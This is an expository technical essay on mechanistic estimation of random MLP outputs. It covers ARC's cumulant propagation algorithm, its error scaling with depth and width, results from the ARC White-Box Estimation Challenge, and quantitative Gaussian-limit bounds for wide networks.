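Cumulant propagation removes that limit by also keeping higher cumulants. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) traces the general algorithm to the organization's 2022 work on estimating the outputs of arithmetic circuits. Several details that make the algorithm accurate are new, and the researchers found them only after they set out to outperform random sampling.

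The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input distribution. For standard Gaussian inputs, the means are 0, the covariance matrix is the identity, and all higher cumulants are 0. The algorithm then updates the cumulants layer by layer, keeping those up to order K. From here on, K is this truncation order, not the kernel as in the previous section. Each layer takes two steps.

The linear step uses the weight matrix W to compute the cumulants of the next preactivations from those of the activations. If the activations have mean vector a and covariance matrix Q, the next preactivations have mean Wa and covariance WQWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. A cumulant of order k involves k neurons, so transforming it uses k copies of W. This step adds no error of its own, but it requires a lot of computation because there are nᵏ cumulants of order k, and multiplying them by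 W takes about nᵏ⁺¹ operations.

**The nonlinear step** introduces the approximation. A nonlinear function mixes cumulants of different orders, so the mean of an activation depends on the mean, the variance and every higher cumulant of its preactivation. To separate these contributions, Wu and colleagues write the function as a sum of the Hermite polynomials 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated when z is a standard Gaussian. For each neuron, the algorithm shifts and rescales the polynomials to match that neuron's mean and variance. The coefficient hₖ of the k-th polynomial is the average k-th derivative of the nonlinear function σ over a Gaussian with that mean and variance. For a ReLU whose preactivation has mean 0 and variance 2, h₀ is 0.56, h₁ is 0.5, h₂ is 0.28 and h₃ is 0.

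The Hermite coefficients already include the sum of all terms built from means and variances, which do not shrink as the width grows. The remaining series is in the covariances and higher cumulants, which do shrink. A Taylor series would contain infinitely many of the terms that do not shrink, even for a smooth function, and it would also fail for the ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

For jointly Gaussian preactivations, this series is the one that Wright and colleagues found. If neurons i and j have covariance q, their activations have covariance

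hᵢ₁hⱼ₁ q + hᵢ₂hⱼ₂ q²/2 + hᵢ₃hⱼ₃ q³/6 + …

In the first hidden layer at width 256, q is typically about 0.125. The first term is then about 0.03 and the second about 0.0006, so dropping everything after the first term causes little error, and the error shrinks as the width grows. Wu and colleagues' more general formula also covers preactivations with nonzero higher cumulants. It has one term for each way of linking the neurons through cumulants, much like the Feynman diagrams of the ensemble theory. The algorithm omits the terms that are too small to matter at truncation order K.

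### Repeated neurons

This truncation fails when the same neuron appears twice. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which is of order 1, so the later terms of the series no longer shrink as the width grows. If the neuron's variance is 2 before the ReLU, the first term gives a variance of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 after it, but the correct value is 1 − 1/π, or about 0.68. An algorithm that kept only the first term would underestimate the variance of every activation in the layer by 27%, at any width, and pass the error on to the next layer.

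The remedy for variances is to compute the variance of σ(z) as the average of σ(z)² minus the square of the average of σ(z). Both averages are one-dimensional Gaussian integrals, which have exact formulas for the ReLU. Higher cumulants with repeated neurons can likewise be written in terms of what Wu and colleagues call power cumulants, which are cumulants of powers of activations from different neurons. For activations x and y, for example, the third cumulant that contains x twice and y once equals Cov(x², y) − 2E(x)Cov(x, y). Wu and colleagues expand the powers of the nonlinear function in Hermite polynomials, as well as the function itself.

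When the truncation order K is odd, the algorithm must also account for some cumulants of the next order. As the table of sizes shows, third cumulants are of order 1/n, but so are fourth cumulants in which the neurons appear in pairs. A calculation that stopped at third cumulants would therefore omit equally large terms. The algorithm needs only the sum of these fourth cumulants over all pairs to reach the intended accuracy, so it tracks that single number. With K = 1, the corresponding number is the sum of the variances of all the neurons in the layer.

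To test whether these adjustments matter, Wu and colleagues removed both and measured the error on networks with four hidden layers and increasing width. With the adjustments, the mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ at large width. Without them, it stayed roughly constant, and at width 256 the simplified algorithm was not competitive with sampling. Widening a network therefore does not correct a badly truncated expansion, even though it brings the preactivations closer to Gaussian. The theorist has to identify every term of a given size before dropping the rest.

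### The covariance case as an algorithm

With K = 2 the whole procedure fits in a few lines. It needs only the weight matrices and the nonlinear function σ.

1. Set the mean vector m to zero and the covariance matrix Q to the identity.
2. Multiply by the next weight matrix W, replacing m with Wm and Q with WQWᵀ. If this was the last weight matrix, return m as the estimate.
3. For each neuron i, take a Gaussian y with mean mᵢ and variance Qᵢᵢ. Calculate three averages over y: aᵢ, the average of σ(y); bᵢ, the average of σ(y)²; and cᵢ, the average of the derivative σ′(y).
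4. Set the neuron's new mean to aᵢ and its new variance to bᵢ − aᵢ². For each pair of different neurons, multiply the old covariance Qᵢⱼ by cᵢcⱼ. Go back to step 2.

For a ReLU neuron with mean m and standard deviation s, let t = m/s. Then a = mΦ(t) + sφ(t), b = (m² + s²)Φ(t) + msφ(t) and c = Φ(t), where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below t.

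In the network with one hidden layer, step 2 gives each hidden preactivation a mean of 0 and a variance of |uⱼ|², and step 3 gives each activation a mean of |uⱼ|/√(2π). The last multiplication then gives Σⱼ wⱼ|uⱼ|/√(2π), the offset calculated earlier, with the right sign for this particular network. This result is exact for one hidden layer, whereas an estimate from 1,000 random inputs would have a typical error of 1.17/√1000, or about 0.04.

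Errors begin with the second hidden layer, whose preactivations are sums of ReLU outputs and so are not exactly Gaussian. Step 4 also introduces error by keeping only the first term of the covariance series. Adding the later terms would make little difference, because Wu and colleagues find that their effect is of lower order in the width. Improving the estimate substantially requires tracking third cumulants.

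### Storing third cumulants as factors

At width 256, a layer has 256³, or about 17 million, third cumulants, counting every ordering of the neurons. For a layer of width n, the linear step would take on the order of n⁴ operations. Wu and colleagues avoid this with a factorized version of the algorithm that never constructs the full array.

A third cumulant arises, for example, when one neuron is correlated with two others and the nonlinear function links the two correlations. In the array of all such contributions, the entry for neurons i, j and k is a sum of products AᵢᵣBⱼᵣCₖᵣ over an index r, averaged over the orderings of i, j and k. The index r takes only a few times n values. The algorithm stores the matrices A, B and C instead of the array. At each layer, it multiplies each matrix by W, which takes about n³ operations.

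The result is the same as before, but each layer adds new columns to A, B and C, and all later layers have to process them. The cost therefore grows with the square of the depth L. Wu and colleagues give the leading terms of the operation counts for ReLU networks:

| Truncation order K | Order of the mean squared error | Operations, basic version | Operations, factorized version |
|---|---|---|---|
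| 1 | 1/n | 4n²L | same |
| 2 | 1/n² | 7n³L | same |
| 3 | 1/n³ | (7/3)n⁴L | 30n³L² |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | (5/4)n⁵L | 24n⁴L² |

Running one input through the network takes about 2n² operations per weight matrix. For four hidden layers of width 256, the calculation with K = 1 takes about as many operations as running two inputs, and with K = 2 it takes about as many as running several hundred. With K = 3, factorizing reduces the leading term to about a fifth of its size.

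### The two theorems

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about the algorithm. Both concern MLPs without biases in which the input, the output and every hidden layer have width n. The depth L is fixed, the nonlinear functions are polynomials, the inputs are standard Gaussian, and the weights are independent Gaussian draws with variance 2/n. The user chooses a target error ε, between 0 and 1, which may shrink as the width grows but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Then, as n goes to infinity:

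- An algorithm exists whose squared error, averaged over the random weights, is at most a constant times ε² for every output. Its running time is at most a constant times n²/ε².
- If ε² is also at most of order 1/n², the running time can be reduced to a constant times n/ε².

Sampling needs about 1/ε² inputs at about n² operations each, or about n²/ε² operations in total. So the basic algorithm takes about as many operations as sampling, and the factorized one is faster by a factor of n. All these figures assume ordinary matrix multiplication. For some targets the gain is larger than the theorems guarantee. Reaching a mean squared error of order 1/n³ takes about n⁵ operations with sampling, n⁴ with the basic algorithm and n³ with the factorized one. The theorems give smaller gains because they also cover targets between two powers of 1/n, where the algorithm has to round K up.

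The condition on the nonlinear functions excludes the ReLU. Wu and colleagues give the full proof for a simpler algorithm, which expands the polynomial directly, then outline in detail the changes needed for the Hermite version used in their experiments. They also list the analytic results that are still missing for other functions.

The constants may depend on the depth and the nonlinear function, and the theorems do not give their values. The Alignment Research Center therefore notes that the theory provides "no guarantee about the performance at any particular width".

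The quantity being estimated belongs to one network, as the second premise requires, but the theorems bound the squared error only on average over all the networks that the random draw could have produced. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of draws can have a squared error more than 100 times the average. The theorems give a user no way to check whether a particular network is one of these, and they do not apply to a network that someone selected for its behavior.

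### Results at width 256

The experiments use ReLU networks. Wu and colleagues divide the mean squared error by the variance of a single output over random inputs, so sampling with N inputs has a normalized error of 1/N. They compare the two methods' errors at equal numbers of arithmetic operations.

With two hidden layers of width 256, the factorized algorithm's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling. With four hidden layers, it was about 10 to 100 times smaller, and in the best cases somewhat more than 100. The advantage at four layers held for computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. The comparison also included quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws do, to test whether a better sampling method would close the gap. It improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

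Networks with the GELU or the hyperbolic tangent showed similar gains, so the gains do not depend on special properties of the ReLU. For the hyperbolic tangent, Wu and colleagues had to add random biases, because without them every output has a mean of exactly zero by symmetry, which leaves nothing to estimate.

Operation counts measure the mathematical method fairly but make the current software look more efficient than it is. Cumulants do not change when the neurons are reordered, but the code ignores this symmetry and does redundant work that the counts leave out. In wall-clock time on a modern GPU, the algorithm still outperformed sampling at two hidden layers but was often slower at greater depth. Wu and colleagues attribute this to unoptimized code and expect more engineering to bring the times into line with the counts.

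A more basic difficulty is that the algorithm performs poorly on narrow networks, where raising K can make the estimate worse because the neglected terms are no longer small. Depth has a similar effect. With eight hidden layers of width 256, the calculation with K = 4 already does worse than sampling.

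## What happens as depth grows relative to width

The ensemble theory and cumulant propagation both become less accurate as depth grows. The third premise requires a known error at a network's actual width and depth, so we need to know how quickly the errors grow and whether the networks people use are shallow enough to keep the errors small.

### An exact fourth moment

For a random ReLU network we can calculate the effect of depth exactly, without an expansion. Take n neurons in each of L hidden layers, no biases, and weights of variance 2/n. Fix an input, and let R be the sum of the squared activations in some hidden layer. Each preactivation in the next layer is then an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 2R/n. After the ReLU, the new sum of squared activations is R × F, with

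F = (2/n) Σⱼ max(gⱼ, 0)²,

where g₁, …, gₙ are independent standard Gaussians. F depends neither on R nor on which neurons below were active, so each layer multiplies the sum by a fresh, independent factor.

By the earlier calculation for one hidden layer, F has mean 1 and variance 5/n, so the average of F² is 1 + 5/n. Given the last hidden layer, the output z is Gaussian, and its variance S is the infinite-width value S₀ times the product of L such factors. Therefore E(S²) = S₀²(1 + 5/n)^L. Since E(z⁴) = 3E(S²), the fourth moment of the output exceeds that of a Gaussian with the same variance by a factor of exactly (1 + 5/n)^L. The first-order theory puts 1 + 5L/n in its place. At width 256 the two compare as follows:

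| Hidden layers L | L/n | Exact factor | First-order factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.016 | 1.080 | 1.078 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 1.167 | 1.156 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 1.363 | 1.313 |
| 32 | 0.125 | 1.857 | 1.625 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 3.45 | 2.25 |
| 128 | 0.5 | 11.9 | 3.5 |
| 256 | 1 | 141 | 6 |

At 32 layers the first-order theory accounts for about three quarters of the excess over 1, and at 256 layers for less than 4% of it. Multiplying out the exact formula explains why:

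(1 + 5/n)^L = 1 + 5L/n + (25/2)L(L − 1)/n² + …

Each additional power of 1/n comes with roughly one additional power of L. In a network with 32 layers of 256 neurons, 1/n² is only 0.000015, but the second-order term is 0.19.

If n grows while L/n stays fixed, the factor approaches e^(5L/n). For L/n = 0.125 it is 1.857 at width 256, 1.865 at width 1,024 and 1.868 in the limit. So a network that gets wider and proportionally deeper comes no closer to Gaussian. (This particular series is finite and all its terms are positive, so every added term helps. Other expansions in 1/n need not be so well behaved.)

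### Depth and width growing together

Hanin's Gaussian limit applies when the depth is fixed and the width grows. When both grow in proportion, the limiting distribution is different. The logarithm of S/S₀ is a sum of L independent terms, each with mean about −5/(2n) and variance about 5/n. By the central limit theorem, the sum is close to Gaussian, with mean −5L/(2n) and variance 5L/n. S is then log-normal, and the output is a Gaussian with a log-normal variance. Hanin and Nica (2018) proved a general theorem of this kind in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* and used it to describe how unstable the gradients of deep ReLU networks are.

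The mean of a log-normal distribution can be far from a typical value. The median of S is 73% of its mean at L/n = 0.125 but only 8% at L/n = 1, where a few draws with very large S keep the mean at S₀. In that limit, half of the fourth moment comes from about four draws in a million. Someone who sampled a hundred thousand such networks would probably see none of these draws and would badly underestimate the fourth moment. The ensemble average is then correct but gives little information about a single network.

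### Residual connections

Most modern architectures add each block's input to its output, a design called a residual connection, and this changes the calculation. Suppose a block consists of one hidden ReLU layer of width n followed by random output weights, and let c be the average squared length of the block's output divided by that of its input. The squared length after the addition then has a relative variance of about

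(4c + 7c²) / ((1 + c)²n).

The 4c term comes from the chance overlap between the block's output and its input. Without the residual connection, the relative variance would be 7/n per block. With c = 1 it is 2.75/n, which still adds up over the blocks. But some designs shrink every block's output as the number of blocks L grows. If c = 1/L, each block contributes about 4/(Ln), so the total is about 4/n at any depth and this fluctuation no longer depends on the ratio L/n.

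Whether residual connections keep the Gaussian limit accurate therefore depends on how strongly the blocks are scaled. In *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, Li, Nica and Roy (2021) studied ReLU networks with residual connections as depth and width grow at a fixed ratio. They again found log-normal behavior that depended on this ratio. In their simulations, the Gaussian limit described even basic properties of standard residual networks poorly, while the log-normal limit described them well. They also found that fewer than half of the ReLUs were active, and that correlations between layers increased the variance of the output.

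### Depth in calculations for one network

For cumulant propagation there is no exact formula to compare with. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its normalized mean squared error is at most c_K(L/n)^K, where c_K depends only on the truncation order K. They base the conjecture on a heuristic analysis and say the dependence on depth is difficult to analyze precisely.

Wu and colleagues checked this on ReLU networks of width 256 with 2 to 12 hidden layers. The error grew roughly as L^K once L was large, so doubling the depth multiplies the error by about 8 for K = 3 and by about 16 for K = 4. Sampling error doesn't grow this way, which is why K = 4 did worse than sampling at eight layers. By the leading terms of the operation counts, the K = 4 calculation at that depth takes as much compute as running more than five million inputs, and sampling is already very accurate with that many. Wu and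 colleagues believe that a sample-free method whose error does not grow with depth is possible, but they don't have one. They list matching sampling at large depth as an open problem even for random networks.

The size of propagation's error depends on L/n, but whether propagation beats sampling depends on L²/n. The K = 2 calculation takes as much compute as running the network on a few times n inputs, and sampling with that many inputs has a normalized error of order 1/n. The conjectured error for K = 2 is of order (L/n)², so its ratio to the sampling error is of order L²/n. For the factorized K = 3 algorithm, the corresponding ratio is of order (L²/n)². If the conjecture is right, the depth at which sampling becomes as accurate as propagation grows only as the square root of the width.

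*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), by a participant in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, compares an analytic baseline with plain sampling at equal compute, over five widths and seven depths. Sampling caught up with the baseline at about 24 layers for width 128 (L²/n = 4.5), 32 layers for width 256 (L²/n = 4), and between 32 and 48 layers for width 512 (L²/n between 2 and 4.5). The crossover came below 24 layers at width 64 and at 48 or more at width 1,024, which is also consistent with L²/n ≈ 4. The grid is coarse, but it rules out a crossover at a fixed L/n.

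### The contest as a test

The contest tested these methods at larger depths. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) organized it with the platform AIcrowd because ARC's own methods "break down as the depth grows" and it was confident that others could improve them. Participants could use any method, including sampling, and ARC encouraged them to use language models. In the longer term, ARC plans to first estimate the behavior of random networks well, then work out how to adapt the methods with each step of training.

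Each submission received the weights of random ReLU networks without biases and had to estimate the mean activation of every neuron in the last layer over Gaussian inputs. The organizers compared the estimates with averages over about a billion inputs. The score, where lower is better, was the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used, with a minimum of 0.1 for that fraction. Exceeding the budget replaced the estimate with zeros. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give the dimensions and budgets, from which the other columns follow:

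| Round | Width | Depth | L/n | L²/n | Exact fourth-moment factor | Budget (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 0.031 | 0.25 | 1.17 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 0.125 | 4 | 1.86 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.016 | 0.25 | 1.08 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

In every round, the budget was enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. Plain sampling is a convenient baseline because it gets the same score anywhere between 10% and 100% of the budget. Halving the number of inputs doubles the error but also halves the compute.

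According to AIcrowd, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The explanations come from participants' write-ups, which language models helped produce. For example, jamesrahenry's digest is LLM-assisted, and Pepper (2026) credits the text of *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* to Claude Opus 5. Most of the figures below are the participants' own measurements, which other teams have only partly repeated.

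### Why propagation fell behind at 32 layers

On the public Phase 1 networks, covariance propagation (K = 2) had a mean squared error of 8.4 × 10⁻⁵. A sampler described in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* (2026), which adjusts its random inputs so that their covariance is exactly right, reached 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 20 times lower. With equal compute, however, jamesrahenry found plain sampling and propagation about equally accurate at this width and depth. The two results are compatible because, by Pepper's figures, covariance propagation uses less than 1% of the compute budget, or about as much arithmetic as 500 inputs. A sampler can use the rest by running more inputs, but propagation has to move to higher cumulants.

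In deep networks, the higher-order cumulants took too much computation and no longer helped much. Pepper calculates that carrying the full set of third cumulants through 32 layers would use 1.4 to 3.4 times the whole budget. An earlier version of jamesrahenry's digest, *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), reports that the participant hyojun_kwon tested ARC's own K = 3 code. The code's gain in accuracy fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where the calculation was also unstable. With K = 4, the program ran out of memory at depth 16.

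In hyojun_kwon's measurements, successive doublings of the depth multiplied the K = 3 error by 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8, where the conjectured law implies 8. Team Puffi fitted growth exponents of 2.69 for K = 3 and 4.13 for K = 4, close to the conjectured 3 and 4. The comparison is rough because the conjecture concerns the error relative to the variance of the output over inputs, which falls with depth. Still, the factor of 11.8 is a reason not to extrapolate from Wu and colleagues' 12 layers to 32.

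Participants proposed several mechanisms, including the accumulation of errors over 32 layers. At criticality, the scaling that keeps signals stable also keeps a small error in the mean activations at nearly its original size as it passes through a layer. One consequence is a consistent bias. The participant pscamillo multiplied the covariance-propagation estimates by 0.992 and cut the squared error by a factor of about three, which matched the accuracy of full third-cumulant propagation with about 1/500 of the compute. Several teams found a similar constant, but nobody has derived it.

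The errors of different layers also partly cancel, so making one part of the calculation more accurate can make the result worse. According to jamesrahenry, the participant trim_qewas replaced the estimated variances with the true ones at every layer, and the final error grew 8.5-fold. If so, the final estimate can be accurate even when the intermediate statistics are wrong, and anyone using those statistics in a safety argument would have to check them separately.

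Depth also makes sampling easier in absolute terms. In a random ReLU network, different inputs produce increasingly similar activations at deeper layers. The participant qi_zhang5 put the variance of a last-layer activation over inputs at about 0.04 in the Phase 1 networks, where the average squared activation is 1, so a few random inputs estimate the mean quite well. Propagation has to calculate the entire mean from the weights, and its errors accumulate over 32 layers.

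Pepper tested which part of the calculation caused the error by supplying the true values of some statistics. With the true third and fourth cumulants of each individual neuron, the final error fell from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. With the true means and covariances at every layer, a related version had an error of 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, 4.7 times better than quasi-Monte Carlo with the same arithmetic. So the formulas for a ReLU are accurate enough if their inputs are right, but the cumulants are hard to obtain at depth.

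Team Puffi reconstructed the fourth cumulants from a few patterns in the covariances, using coefficients fitted on 160 public networks. The error was 77% lower than with K = 3 and 48% lower than with K = 4, and the method needed a small fraction of the computation that K = 4 does. The error was still about eight times that of a good sampling design on the same networks.

### The wider, shallower networks of Phase 2

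For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. They still expected 16 layers to be a challenge. The new depth-to-width ratio, L/n, equals that of a network with four layers of width 256, a size at which Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling by a factor of 10 to 100.

*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a largely LLM-generated write-up from August, describes an early entry that combined the two approaches, weighting covariance propagation at 75% and sampling with about 4,000 inputs at 25%. Sampling alone had 2.65 times the squared error of propagation alone. But the two errors were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), so averaging canceled part of each, and the blend's squared error was 24.85% lower than propagation's. The weights had been fixed before the full test, and the best possible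 weighting would have improved the result by only another 0.1%.

Better propagation soon made this blend obsolete. 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, a September post by a one-person team whose code Claude wrote, reports the following errors on the public test networks:

| Method | Mean squared error | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation (K = 2) | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% |
| Third cumulants added (K = 3) | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% |
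| Approximate fourth cumulants added | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 49% |
| Same approach after cost reductions | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% |

Third cumulants now improved the estimate almost 90-fold, compared with a factor of only 1.3 in networks with 32 layers of width 256. The final score was about 200 times better than pure sampling's. Adding sampling to this estimate was no longer worthwhile. 504aldo calculated that a hybrid would help only if the sampler's variance fell by a factor of at least 33, and the best reduction available was a factor of 1.5.

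The published K = 3 algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the compute budget. 504aldo reduced the computation with exact algebra, faster matrix multiplication, and a compressed representation of the third cumulants created in early layers. Those early contributions remain important to the end, and leaving out even one layer's contribution raised the error about fourfold. For the fourth cumulants, 504aldo used a shortcut that treats them as proportional to the covariances, with one constant per layer fitted on eight public networks. 504aldo has no validated explanation for this proportionality, so there is no reason to expect it to hold for other kinds of networks.

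The K = 2 results also test the L²/n rule. L²/n is 4 at the crossover and 0.25 in Phase 2, so under the rule covariance propagation should have roughly a sixteenth of sampling's error with equal compute. 504aldo's figures give about a thirteenth.

On 10 September 2026, the leading entry had an error of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ at 16% of the budget, and 504aldo could not identify its method. Submissions closed on 17 October. A participant wrote on a forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November, but searches up to early December found no published final results, so the ranking on fresh networks is still unknown. However, a 200-fold advantage over sampling is unlikely to depend on which random networks the organizers drew.

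### Ratios in practical networks

The contest networks are artificial. In a 2022 discussion of their book, under a post by jylin04 on the forum LessWrong, Roberts and Yaida wrote that many practical networks, from a simple MLP to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, perform well at depth-to-width ratios of about 0.01, or at most 0.1, and concluded that the leading correction should be fairly accurate for such networks.

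The largest version of GPT-3 has 96 layers and represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by 12,288 numbers, so its ratio of depth to width is 0.0078. A smaller version with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token has a ratio of 0.023. Meta's later Llama 3.1, with 126 layers and 16,384 numbers per token, has a ratio of 0.0077. An MLP with the largest GPT-3's dimensions would have an L²/n of 0.75, so covariance propagation should still beat sampling there.

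Whether the leading correction is accurate enough depends on the network's depth-to-width ratio, L/n. For a wide ReLU MLP at a ratio of 0.01, the fourth-moment factor is 1.051 and the first-order theory gives 1.050. A ratio of 0.1 is not small enough for the theory to be this accurate, since the factor is 1.65 and the theory gives 1.50. Roberts and Yaida say that the truncation error is of order (L/n)², which would suggest an error of 0.01 at that ratio. The actual error is 0.15, because the coefficient of (L/n)² is 12.5.

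They also argue that good networks should have small depth-to-width ratios. In their theory, a larger ratio lets a network change its internal features more during training, which usually helps. It also makes the gradients vary more from one random initialization to another, which makes training harder. Performance should therefore peak at some intermediate ratio. In an appendix to the book, they use information theory to calculate this optimum and find that the expansion is still usable there. They add that empirical results indirectly support this.

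The trade-off is plausible for plain MLPs, but it explains the shapes of existing language models less well, because their designers also choose shapes to suit their hardware. Hardware can compute the parts of a wide layer in parallel but has to compute successive layers in order. Residual connections and normalization also reduce the problems that depth causes, so an optimal depth-to-width ratio calculated without them may not apply.

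A commenter in the same discussion objected that the theory works best for networks that learn the least, because the expansion is most accurate when the depth-to-width ratio is small, and a small ratio means less change in the features. Roberts and Yaida agreed that lowering the ratio reduces feature learning, but replied that practical networks perform well at small ratios. Their reply assumes the NTK parametrization. Under the maximal update parametrization, features change even at infinite width, and Roberts and Yaida acknowledge that many of their tools do not apply there.

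### What the ratio means for a transformer

In a transformer such as GPT-3, "width" can refer to several things. Each of GPT-3's 96 layers contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block. The MLP's hidden layer has 49,152 neurons, the vector passed between blocks has 12,288 numbers per token, and each attention head works with 128 numbers per token. Dividing 96 layers by these widths gives depth-to-width ratios of 0.002, 0.0078 and 0.75, respectively. Counting the attention and MLP blocks as separate layers doubles all three ratios.

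Using the smallest width probably overstates the problem, because the heads work in parallel, their outputs are combined, and the residual connection carries the token's full vector around them. In a plain MLP, the narrowest layers would dominate the correction, and 0.75 would be alarming. However, we can't infer from this difference what number to use instead.

The product of L factors also disappears, because GPT-3 normalizes each token's vector before it enters a block. The size of a block's output therefore doesn't depend on the size of the vector, and the blocks add to the vector without multiplying its fluctuations. With random MLP blocks of equal strength, the relative variance of the vector's squared length stays of order 1/n however many blocks there are, so L/n overestimates this statistic. GPT-3 also uses GPT-2's initialization, which shrinks the blocks' output weights as the number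 of blocks grows. Errors in the relations between tokens, or between different inputs, could still accumulate with depth, and attention introduces products of activations that the MLP formulas don't cover.

Dinan, Yaida and Zhang (2023) extended the effective theory to transformers in *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*. They analyzed how signals and gradients pass through wide transformers, derived rules for scaling the initialization and training settings with width, and tried the rules on vision and language models. These training runs test whether the scaling rules are useful, but they don't measure how large the finite-width corrections are in a given transformer. We therefore can't estimate GPT-3's error by multiplying its depth-to-width ratio of 0.0078 by the ReLU coefficient of 5.

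## Whether the error of a truncated expansion is known

Roberts and Yaida regard the error of their theory as understood because the terms they drop are of order (L/n)². In the ReLU example at L/n = 0.1, however, the actual error was about 15 times (L/n)². The order of the dropped terms does not give a number for the error or a reason to believe such a number, and the third premise requires both.

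### What an order statement leaves out

The statement "the error is of order (L/n)²" does not specify the constant in front of (L/n)² or the width beyond which the limit holds.

For the fourth moment of a ReLU network we can find the missing numbers, because we have the exact factor (1 + 5/n)^L. With x = 5L/n, the error of the first-order formula is at most

eˣ − 1 − x ≤ (x²/2) eˣ,

which is 12.5(L/n)² multiplied by e^(5L/n). At L/n = 0.01 the exponential is 1.05 and hardly matters. At L/n = 1 it is 148, and with 256 layers of width 256 the actual error is 135, not 12.5. So the order statement is a fair description only while L/n is well below one fifth.

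The constant also changes with the nonlinear function. In a linear network the exact factor is (1 + 2/n)^L, so the coefficient of (L/n)² is 2, and the error at L/n = 0.1 is 0.02. In a network with no biases and a step function, which outputs 1 for positive preactivations and 0 otherwise, the factor is 1 + 1/n at any depth. On average half the neurons are active regardless of the signal's strength, so a fluctuation in one layer does not reach the next.

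Hanin describes the techniques in Roberts and Yaida's book as being at "a physics level of rigor". His own proofs hold the depth L fixed, so they give an error of order 1/n² in the width n, with a constant that may depend on L in any way. He worked out the growth with L only for a few cumulants of a single input, so an error of order (L/n)² is an extrapolation for other quantities.

### Distances from the Gaussian limit

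Probabilists have taken another approach to the error, using inequalities called quantitative central limit theorems, which bound various distances between the output distribution of a random network and its Gaussian limit. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The Kolmogorov distance is the largest such difference over events of the form "the output is at most t", and the convex distance is the largest over events in which a list of outputs falls in a convex region. The Wasserstein distances measure how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, either on average (Wasserstein-1) or as a root mean square (Wasserstein-2).

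*Quantitative Gaussian Approximation of Randomly Initialized Deep Neural Networks* (Basteri and Trevisan, 2022) gave the first convergence rate for deep networks. For any finite set of inputs and any activation function with bounded slope, the Wasserstein-2 distance between the network's output distribution and its Gaussian approximation is at most a constant times the sum of 1/√width over the hidden layers. The proof proceeds layer by layer. At each step, it replaces the layer below with its Gaussian approximation, whose neurons are exactly independent, and adds the resulting error to the total.

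The constant depends on the nonlinear function, the inputs and the depth, and each layer's contribution to it shrinks or grows exponentially with the number of layers above. For a ReLU network of width n with weight variance 2/n, the contribution grows by a factor of √2 per layer, so 32 hidden layers multiply the first layer's contribution by about 46,000. The true departure from a Gaussian grows far more slowly, roughly in proportion to the ratio of depth to width while that ratio is small. The proof overestimates the growth because it uses only the fact that the ReLU's slope never exceeds 1 and doesn't account for the ReLU removing half of the signal.

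Such a bound is hard to test numerically because sampling adds its own error. The method in *Gaussian Processes as Approximations of Random Neural Networks* (Trevisan, 2023) is to draw N networks and N samples from the Gaussian limit, then compute the distance between the two sets. Sampling adds an error of about N^(−α), where α can be as small as one divided by the number of output values. With ten output values, a million networks could leave an error of about 0.25.

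Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, found the best possible rate for one input. The total variation and Wasserstein-1 distances between the distribution of the network's output and a Gaussian are at most C/n and at least C₀/n, where n is the width and C and C₀ are positive constants. A Gaussian without corrections therefore cannot be more accurate than order 1/n, and any improvement has to come from the corrections. For several inputs, they prove a rate of 1/√n in the convex distance and conjecture that the true rate is 1/n. For the whole function over a region of inputs, their Wasserstein-2 bound falls only as n^(−1/8), so halving the bound requires a network 256 times as wide.

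*Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights are Very Close to Gaussian* (Trevisan, 2023) then reached a rate of 1/n for any finite set of inputs whose infinite-width covariances are not degenerate. Other work widens the conditions. *Normal approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* (2023) covers some nonlinear functions with unbounded slope, and *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives explicit Wasserstein-2 bounds and simulations of the distance.

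Favaro and colleagues only partly describe how their constants depend on quantities other than the width, and leave the rest open. For a ReLU network with L hidden layers of width n, we can guess the constant from the first correction. This gives a total variation distance of about 0.88L/n, or 0.014 for four hidden layers of width 256. But the guess comes from the truncated expansion, so using it to bound the truncation error would be circular.

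### A bound with the constants filled in

Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, gives a bound with a slower rate but with constants that can be evaluated. For a ReLU network without biases, with weight variance 2/n and an input whose squared components average 1, the Kolmogorov distance is at most about 87√(L/n).

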